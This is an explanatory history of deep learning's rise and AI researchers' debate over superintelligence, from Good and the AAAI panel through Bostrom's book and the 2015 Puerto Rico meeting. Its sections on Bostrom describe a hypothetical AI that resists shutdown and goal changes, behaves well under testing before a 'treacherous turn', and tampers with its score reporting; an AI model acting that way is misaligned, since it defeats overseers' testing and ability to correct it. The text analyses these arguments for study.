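# The deep learning revolution and the debate among AI researchers about superintelligence, 2015–2017

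## What the terms mean, and what AI researchers thought before 2012

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Between 2012 and 2017, one family of methods, deep learning, overtook older ones in recognising images, recognising speech and playing games. In those years AI researchers also began to argue publicly about whether machines might one day far exceed people at nearly everything, which is called superintelligence, and whether that would put people in danger. Most of them had not discussed the subject before 2012.

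Participants in the debate often conflated four separate questions: whether human-level AI is possible, when it might arrive, whether it would be dangerous, and whether anyone should start working on the danger now. A researcher can believe human-level AI is a century away and still want that work to start now, or expect it within twenty years and not think it would be dangerous.

### Neural networks and training

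A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights stand for the strengths of the connections between cells. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last produces an answer, such as "sunset". A deep network is one with many layers.

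A learning algorithm, not a person, sets the network's weights, which start at arbitrary values. For each training photograph, the algorithm compares the network's output with a label that a person has supplied, then changes every weight very slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. After a great many photographs, errors become rare. The network also learns during training which features of an image matter, whereas older vision programs relied on people to choose features such as edges or corners.

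Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped develop these methods, pointed out in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that memorising the training examples would be easy but fairly useless. Researchers want a network to generalise, meaning to give correct answers on photographs that were not used in training, so they test it on new ones.

For a long time most of the field thought that deep networks could not be trained well. Training a network is like walking downhill in a landscape where each position is one setting of all the weights and the height is the error. A neural network's landscape has many valleys, and researchers expected training to get stuck in one much higher than the lowest. Bengio recalled that networks of more than two or three layers had often failed, and that in the mid-2000s the prevailing attitude made it hard to publish on them or even to persuade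 graduate students to work on them. His group and others later found that in a large enough network most of the valleys are nearly as low as the lowest, so it matters little which one training ends in.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI handles one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person, though researchers have never agreed on the exact meaning. "Human-level AI" often means the same thing.

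The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined the terms more precisely. He counted a machine as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. His next level was a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his highest was superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Superintelligence is more usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a pocket calculator is not a superintelligence even though it outperforms everyone at arithmetic. Chalmers also proposed, for the purposes of his argument, to judge intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids having to settle first whether a machine is conscious.

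Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought that researchers simply assumed progress in narrow AI brings general AI closer. He called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Melanie Mitchell (2021) retold the comparison with approval in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The comparison does not explain how to tell whether a particular advance in narrow AI is a step towards general AI.

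### Turing's remark and Good's argument

The worry that machines might take control is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that once machines started to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) placed this passage near the start of a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

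Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good, a statistician, supplied a mechanism. He had a first version by 1959. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he added, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in five steps:

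1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
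5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the passage tend to stop before the proviso, as James Barrat complained in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also tend to leave out the opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that one would exist within the twentieth century, and that it would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date, and his guess about neural circuitry looked eccentric for decades but no longer does. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in the paper's first sentence should read "extinction", because international competition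 would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

The argument has two weaknesses. The first is the assumption that somebody will build the first machine, although Good did offer a reason for it. He argued that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. The second is step 4. A better designer produces a better design, but none of the five steps specifies how much better. If each generation can add only half as much improvement as the one before, the gains add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, and the total never exceeds twice the first improvement.

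Chalmers described a companion idea that uses the same sum in the opposite way. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so an unlimited number of doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would stop the process eventually, as Chalmers said, but perhaps at a point far above the human brain. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next, and in 2010 nobody had the measurements to settle that question.

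Chalmers restated Good's argument as separate claims that a critic might deny: human-level AI will exist before long, AI above the human level soon after that, and superintelligence soon after that. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters", which covers wars, bans and simple unwillingness. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion is much milder than the popular versions. He based the first claim on the brain, arguing that it is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. Some philosophers objected that the brain does something no computer program can, and Chalmers replied that engineers might then build a machine that is not an ordinary computer. He said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance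 of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

### Why the field kept its distance

Chalmers remarked that AI researchers might be expected to find all this of great interest, but in practice did not. A large part of the reason is the field's history of failed forecasts. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer able to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

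Instead, the field entered the first AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse after promises are not kept. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little the perceptron could do. In 1973 official reviews in Britain and the United States were pessimistic about the field's prospects, and both countries then cut funding sharply. Money returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules written down by human specialists, and for a large Japanese programme that aimed at more ambitious AI. But the specialists relied on common sense that they had never put into the rules, so expert systems failed on cases the rules did not cover. A second winter began at the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was told not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in her job applications.

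Many who worked on machine learning, the study of programs that improve from data, stopped calling themselves AI researchers, and those who kept the name mostly moved to narrower problems. Vincent Conitzer, a computer science professor at Duke University, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the field had fought hard for scientific respect and avoided anything that sounded like hype or lay outside science. Narrow problems were also real obstacles, and solving them did some good. Planning software, for example, scheduled the observations of the Hubble Space Telescope. Each famous success, most notably in chess, had come from special-purpose techniques that did not carry over to other tasks, so researchers grew used to concluding that the hard part must lie elsewhere.

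Good's idea of an intelligence explosion suffered from its association with the "singularity", a word that the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made popular and that people used for different things. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) traced much of the confusion to the word's use for two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and may threaten humanity, and another in which people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Films added a third scenario, the robot uprising. Critics often attacked the film version, although nearly everyone who wrote seriously about the risk had rejected the idea of malevolent robots and worried instead about machines indifferent to people.

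Some of these reasons are better than others. Fifty years of failed forecasts are evidence about the second question, when human-level AI might come, and so is the fact that researchers repeatedly found their latest success did not generalise. Neither is much evidence about whether such a machine would be safe. The fear of looking unserious is not evidence about any of the four questions, but it probably did as much as the other reasons to keep the subject out of the conferences.

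### Who did discuss it

The discussion continued at the edges of AI research. A small community of researchers kept AGI as an explicit goal. One of them, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s. The Singularity Institute, an independent non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran workshops and public summits on the intelligence explosion and how to make its outcome good for people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the topic at Oxford University.

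A few established academics also took part. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written about machines overtaking people since the 1980s, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised symposia on the prospect at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers's paper, which began with an invitation to the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit, drew 26 published responses, and he answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The discussion of the paper was mostly among philosophers, and AI researchers had examined the question as a group only once.

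### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The occasion was a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. The panel was made up of leading AI researchers and included nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Ng, Dietterich and Etzioni also took part in the later public debate.

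AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, and to respond to concerns that people could lose control of intelligent machines. In its request, it mentioned Good and Vinge by name. It also asked whether the field should adopt guidelines for research, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. The members split into groups on long-term concerns and control, on potentially disruptive advances, and on ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

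*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported the outcome that August. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The panel was fairly far-sighted about these problems. Its members wanted work on privacy, systems that could explain their reasoning, legal liability for the errors of autonomous systems, and the risk that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build better malware.

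Despite this scepticism, members agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely one was. Members' views also differed. David McAllester, who chaired the group on long-term concerns and control, expected machines to design better versions of themselves eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades.

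The report contains little evidence about the danger. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a rationale for the scientists' comfort but did not explain it, and they gave no probabilities or dates. The closest they came to giving a reason was the pace of the field. They wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing. That was a fair description of AI in 2009, but it meant the panel's calm depended on a rate of progress that could change.

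Panel members presented the findings in a one-hour session at IJCAI, the field's international joint conference, in July 2009. The promised final report had still not replaced the interim one when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted their text in a collection of essays as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The study had one lasting result, a Stanford project meant to review AI's effects on society for a century. Horvitz (2014) traced the project back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

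Selman returned to the episode in a 2015 talk, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that developments called for careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside AI and sounded alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

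## Deep learning's first results and Bostrom's case for concern, 2012–2014

The improvement in machine perception that Selman described became obvious in the autumn of 2012, at an annual contest in recognising photographs.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs from the web, labelled by people hired online. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, trained a program on them, and tested it on 150,000 new photographs. Each photograph had only one correct label, even if it showed several things, so the program could make five guesses. Its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

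A team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, later known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network with eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable weights. The first five layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Once the network has learned to detect a diagonal edge in one corner, it can detect one anywhere, and it needs far fewer weights than a network that must learn each position separately. The last three layers combine what the earlier ones detect into a probability for each category.

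A network this large can memorise its training photographs, so the team used two methods to prevent that. They trained it on pieces of 224 by 224 pixels, cut at random from images of 256 by 256, and on mirror images of those pieces, which gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers each time the network processed a training image, so that no unit could depend on particular others being active.

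The other obstacle was time. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games, which do many simple calculations at once. The network was too large for one chip's memory, so they split it across two. Training took 90 passes through the photographs, over five to six days. They also used a very simple kind of unit, which passes on its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A smaller test network reached the same error rate six times faster with these units than with the older kind.

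Their best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, but part of it had trained on extra photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) gives official results of 16.4% for the Toronto entry that used only the contest's own photographs and 26.2% for the second-placed team, from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto team got 16.4% by averaging five networks, but a single one scored 18.2%, so averaging explains little of the lead.

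The winner in 2010 had an error of 28.2%, so the best method with hand-designed features had gained about two points in two years. The neural network gained almost ten more at once. Researchers had set convolutional networks aside in the 1990s for methods with better mathematical foundations. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gave the two usual explanations for their return: a very large set of labelled photographs, and GPUs fast enough to train on it. Krizhevsky and his co-authors agreed in a prologue to a later reprint, writing that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than anyone had in the 1980s. They also recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a neural network paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

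This explanation mattered for the question of when human-level AI might come. The team wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Both were already coming for commercial reasons largely unrelated to AI research, so further progress did not depend on a new idea. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%. The human figure comes mostly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories, many of them dog breeds, and then labelled 1,500 photographs himself. The networks had beaten a person at a repetitive classification task, but this did not show that they could see as well as people do.

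### Learning Atari games from the screen

DeepMind, a small London company that openly aimed to build AGI, combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied the combination to seven video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the late 1970s. The program received the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score and a list of possible joystick actions, but no explanation of what a ball or an enemy was.

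The network, called a deep Q-network or DQN, estimates a quantity written Q(s, a). This is the total future reward the player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ slightly below one, so that earlier points count for more. If the estimates are right, they satisfy

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation) ],

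where r is the immediate reward. Training consists of reducing the gap between the two sides. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the network values "fire" at 5. The program fires, earns 1 point and reaches a screen where the best action has an estimated value of 6. The right-hand side comes to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the learning algorithm changes the weights to move the estimate from 5 towards 6.4. Repeated often enough, this carries the value of a reward back to the actions that led to it. The program plays almost at random to begin with, and it stores its recent experience and keeps training on random samples from it.

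DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, apart from one small change for Space Invaders, made because the program had been looking only at frames in which the lasers were invisible. The table gives the average scores that Mnih and colleagues published. The last column, calculated from those scores, uses the scale DeepMind later adopted, on which random play is 0% and the human player is 100%.

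| Game | Random play | DQN | Expert human | DQN on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program beat the expert at three games but did far worse at three others. Mnih and colleagues explained that the three hard games require a strategy that extends over a long time.

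In February 2015 DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature*, with 49 games, longer training and a refined algorithm. Space Invaders was now one of the successes. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN outperformed earlier learning methods in 43 of the games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it, knocking out bricks.

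DeepMind counted the program as human-level at a game if it reached 75% on the scale above, and it did so in 29 of the 49 games. The professional tester did better in some of those 29, so the usual summary, that the program beat people at all of them, is too generous. Borenstein (2015) gives that summary in *HAL wins*, an Associated Press report.

DQN did worst in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. DQN began by pressing buttons at random, which almost never gets a player that far, so it had no reward to learn from and scored zero.

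### Generality or pattern recognition

Researchers who saw the Atari work as a step towards general AI pointed out that one algorithm had learned many games, whereas Deep Blue could play only one. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent". Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, that combining the two kinds of learning was "a big deal". Emma Brunskill of Carnegie Mellon University said that it brought general-purpose agents closer. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who would later argue against the idea of a singularity, was also impressed. In *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* (2015), he stressed that the program had started with no background knowledge of the games.

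But DeepMind used the same method to train a separate network for each of the 49 games, and no network could play more than one. Gibney noted that mastering one game did not make a system any better at tackling the next. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, admitted this to Borenstein and said that by some standards the program was not as smart as a toddler, though he called it "the first rung of the ladder".

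Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had already used the same image to make the opposite point. In his 2012 *New Yorker* article "Is 'Deep Learning' a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?", he wrote that a better ladder does not necessarily get anyone to the moon. He thought deep learning had no good way to represent abstract knowledge, such as what objects are for and how people typically use them.

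Lake, Ullman and two other cognitive scientists made the most detailed case for this view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They argued that deep learning did pattern recognition, finding features that predict a label or a score, whereas human intelligence depends on building a model of how the world works. Their test case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN played it for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human tester had practised, and reached less than 10% of the tester's score. Two of the scientists watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched or beat the tester after at most 20 minutes of practice.

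They also pointed out that a person who has learned Frostbite can immediately pursue a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or dying as quickly as possible. DQN would need retraining for each goal, and even a change in the screen's colours would ruin its play.

One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people arrive with years of experience of objects, movement and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that people have this head start, but replied that machines should have it too. That is reasonable advice to engineers, but it leaves open whether the knowledge must be designed in, as they were inclined to think, or whether a network could learn it from enough varied data.

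The low Frostbite score turned out to be weak evidence about what deep learning could do. Within about a year, improved versions of DQN reached 83% and then 96% of the tester's score. *Learning to Play* (2026) records that a successor had succeeded at 57 Atari games by 2020. The slow learning was a better objection, since one improved version still played barely above random after two hours.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, took a position between the two camps. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that if a newborn baby learned the games as DQN had, "you would think it was possessed". He attributed DQN's failures to its having only single joystick movements, whereas people plan with large, abstract actions such as "unlock the door". Russell thought there were two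 or three problems of this kind, and he could not see any major obstacle to human-level AI if researchers solved them all. He gave no date, and nobody knew how hard those problems were.

### The growth of the field

Deep learning moved into industry quickly. In November 2012, Markoff (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that companies were seeing startling gains in vision, speech recognition and drug discovery, and that Apple's Siri already used the technology. Krizhevsky and his co-authors later recalled that computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two.

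The companies also hired the people who had kept neural network research going. In March 2013, Google bought the start-up that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed. Facebook appointed LeCun to lead a new AI laboratory that December, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng in May 2014. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Gibney, DeepMind had grown from 80 researchers to 140 by February 2015, partly by recruiting from universities. Attendance at Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the main machine learning conference, rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to nearly 4,000 in 2015.

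These figures show how much confidence and money had entered the field. They are poor evidence of progress toward general AI, since a company can profit from better photo search without getting any closer to it. The money also affected the debate, because several of the best-known researchers in it now worked for companies with a commercial interest in how the public saw AI.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

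Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in July 2014. Bostrom took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and asked what the resulting machine would do. He did not base his case on deep learning, and wrote in the preface that he was not arguing that a big breakthrough in AI was near. His argument has five main premises.

**Bostrom argued that people would eventually build machines that match human intelligence, and then machines that far exceed it.** He described several routes to superintelligence, including simulating a human brain in detail, and thought AI the most likely to reach it first. He cited a survey of experts on when this would happen but treated all such forecasts with caution.

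**The step from human level to superintelligence might be fast.** He expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate, and if it rises faster, growth slows down. Good's argument had the same uncertainty in a less exact form.

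Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took days or less. He leaned towards a rapid one, partly because the last missing piece of human-level AI might be software. If powerful computers were already plentiful when someone found it, the first human-level program could immediately run in many copies or at great speed. A project that pulled far ahead of its rivals this way might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to shape the future as it liked.

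**Intelligence and final goals can vary independently.** Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that more or less any level of this skill could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have calculating the digits of pi as its only goal. Similarly, if DeepMind had reversed the sign of the score for its Atari player, the same algorithm would have learned to lose just as efficiently. Bostrom needed his last premise to argue that strange goals are likely, because the orthogonality thesis is only that they are possible.

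**Very different final goals lead to similar instrumental goals.** A system cannot pursue its goal if someone switches it off or changes that goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent both. Nearly any goal is also easier to reach with more intelligence, better technology and more resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that such "drives" would appear in advanced AI systems unless designers counteracted them.

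**It is very hard to give a machine goals that people would be content to see fully achieved.** Human values are complicated, and nobody can write them down as a formula. A simple substitute may look adequate until a powerful system finds a way to satisfy it that nobody wanted. For example, a system told to make people smile could succeed by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. Russell considered this difficulty the most convincing part of the case for concern. He gave Quanta Magazine the example of a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty.

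Bostrom concluded from these premises that if people create superintelligence before they learn how to control it, the default outcome may well be an existential catastrophe. By that he meant human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's best-known example combines the premises. Suppose engineers build an AI to run a factory and give it the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

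1. At first the system controls only the factory. It reduces waste and output rises, so every test suggests that it is working properly.
2. It becomes able to improve its own software. A more capable system can make more paperclips, so its goal favours the improvement, and before long it is far more capable than its engineers.
3. It can now predict that the engineers would be horrified if it went on to use the whole planet for paperclips. The prediction does not alter its goal, which refers to paperclips and makes no mention of what the engineers had in mind.
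4. It can also predict that they would switch it off if they knew its plans. While they are still able to do so, the plan that yields the most paperclips includes behaving well. Bostrom called the later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn".
5. Once nobody can stop it, it turns all available matter and energy into paperclips and the machinery for making them. People die because they need the same resources.

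Bostrom argued that even a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, could lead an AI to use resources without limit, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. After counting once, it might put the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and after counting again, at one in a million. Each further check would make success slightly more probable, and the goal does not penalize using resources, so the system would never stop building better counting equipment. Telling it to stop at 95% certainty would help but would not rule out an extravagant plan, because taking over the planet would also give more than a 95% chance of making a million paperclips.

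The fourth step most undermines ordinary engineering practice, because engineers normally establish that a machine is safe by testing it, and the dangerous system in this example passes every test. To do so, the system must understand its own situation, plan over a long period and keep a single goal throughout. DQN could do none of this. Russell discussed a related problem, in which a machine tampers with the device that reports its score instead of earning the score. He noted that DQN could not do this because it acted only inside the game and had no robot arm to reach the console.

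### Which premises depend on dates

Much of the later argument about Bostrom's book was about when human-level AI would arrive. Most of his premises do not depend on that.

| Premise | Does it depend on the date? |
|---|---|
| Machines will eventually exceed human intelligence | No. It is enough that it happens at some time. |
| The takeoff might be fast | In part. A later arrival would leave more computing power ready for the first human-level program. |
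| Goals and intelligence can vary independently | No |
| Different goals lead to similar instrumental goals | No |
| Human values are hard to specify | No, but the date determines how long people have to solve the problem. |

The date matters much more to whether work should start now, though a distant date does not settle that question. If the control problem might take 50 years to solve, and human-level AI might arrive 20 to 200 years from now, waiting for clear signs that it was close would be risky. Several AI researchers objected that early work would be useless because nobody yet knew what such machines would look like, in which case waiting would do little harm.

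### How the argument has held up

Philosophers and computer scientists have since examined Bostrom's premises, and the claim about instrumental goals now has some mathematical support. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved that in simplified decision problems with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which often includes avoiding being switched off. The theorems assume perfectly optimal behaviour and goals drawn from the whole range of possibilities, and neither assumption describes a trained network well.

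J. Dmitri Gallow reached a less alarming result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to study what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep more choices for later and, as Bostrom had predicted, preserve its desires. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. He and Turner and colleagues disagree partly about which situations to count, because a typical choice has little to do with power, but a system able to take over a planet would face some choices that do.

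The orthogonality thesis has held up well as a claim about what is possible. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that Bostrom used "intelligence" in two senses. They argued that a machine would need general intelligence to outdo people at everything, and that this should include thinking about whether its goals are worth having, but that the thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding means to ends. The objection exposes a missing step in Bostrom's argument but does not refute it, because a machine could think carefully about its goals and still keep them, as people often do.

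The idea of a fast takeoff has drawn heavier criticism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argued that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. He cited a finding that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance had risen a great deal. But chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept adding researchers, and a machine that can copy itself could add them far more cheaply. The evidence is a reason not to assume an intelligence explosion, but it is too indirect to rule one out.

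The premise about human values has changed the most. In 2014 it was natural to imagine that programmers would have to write those values out in code. A year later, Russell suggested to Quanta Magazine that machines could learn them from behaviour, and from the enormous record of human actions and attitudes in books, films and web pages. Language models trained on such text now usually interpret everyday requests correctly, so a machine that misunderstands "make some paperclips" looks less plausible than it did. But the machine in Bostrom's example knows exactly what its engineers wanted and has no goal of doing it, and that part of the problem remains.

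### The public warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book appeared, the British newspaper the *Independent* published the year's best-known warning about AI, an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, and that machines that did so might out-invent human researchers and develop weapons that people could not understand. They mentioned self-driving cars, digital assistants and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as signs of progress.

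Russell was the only AI researcher of the four. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for work on the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Critics could fairly say that these three had no special knowledge of AI, but Russell had co-written the textbook that most of the critics' students used to learn the subject. Its first edition, in 1994, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?".

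The article was less gloomy than its reputation. Its authors wrote that AI could be "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" and complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on which it would be. Eden later quoted only the second half, as "the worst thing to happen to humanity in history", and many headlines had the same slant. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

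Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX but was not an AI researcher, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon".

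Musk's demon metaphor did not help Bostrom's argument, because it suggested a malevolent machine, which Bostrom had carefully excluded. But many AI researchers first encountered the subject through the headlines, and some of them responded to those rather than to Bostrom's book.

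## The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter, 2015

Max Tegmark, the physicist who had put together the *Independent* article, next brought AI researchers together with the people who were warning about their work. In April 2014, 33 people met at his home to discuss threats to humanity from technology, and decided to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a *Washington Post* feature, says FLI had no paid staff and two film actors on its board. Nine months after the meeting, FLI held a closed conference on the future of AI.

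### Who met whom

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University centre that he had also co-founded, helped FLI fund and organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names an organising committee of eleven that included Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

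FLI invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak freely. As a result, nearly all accounts of the meeting come from organisers and participants. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a sceptical account by an outsider, called the event "genuinely secretive" and reported that FLI would not provide a complete list of attendees.

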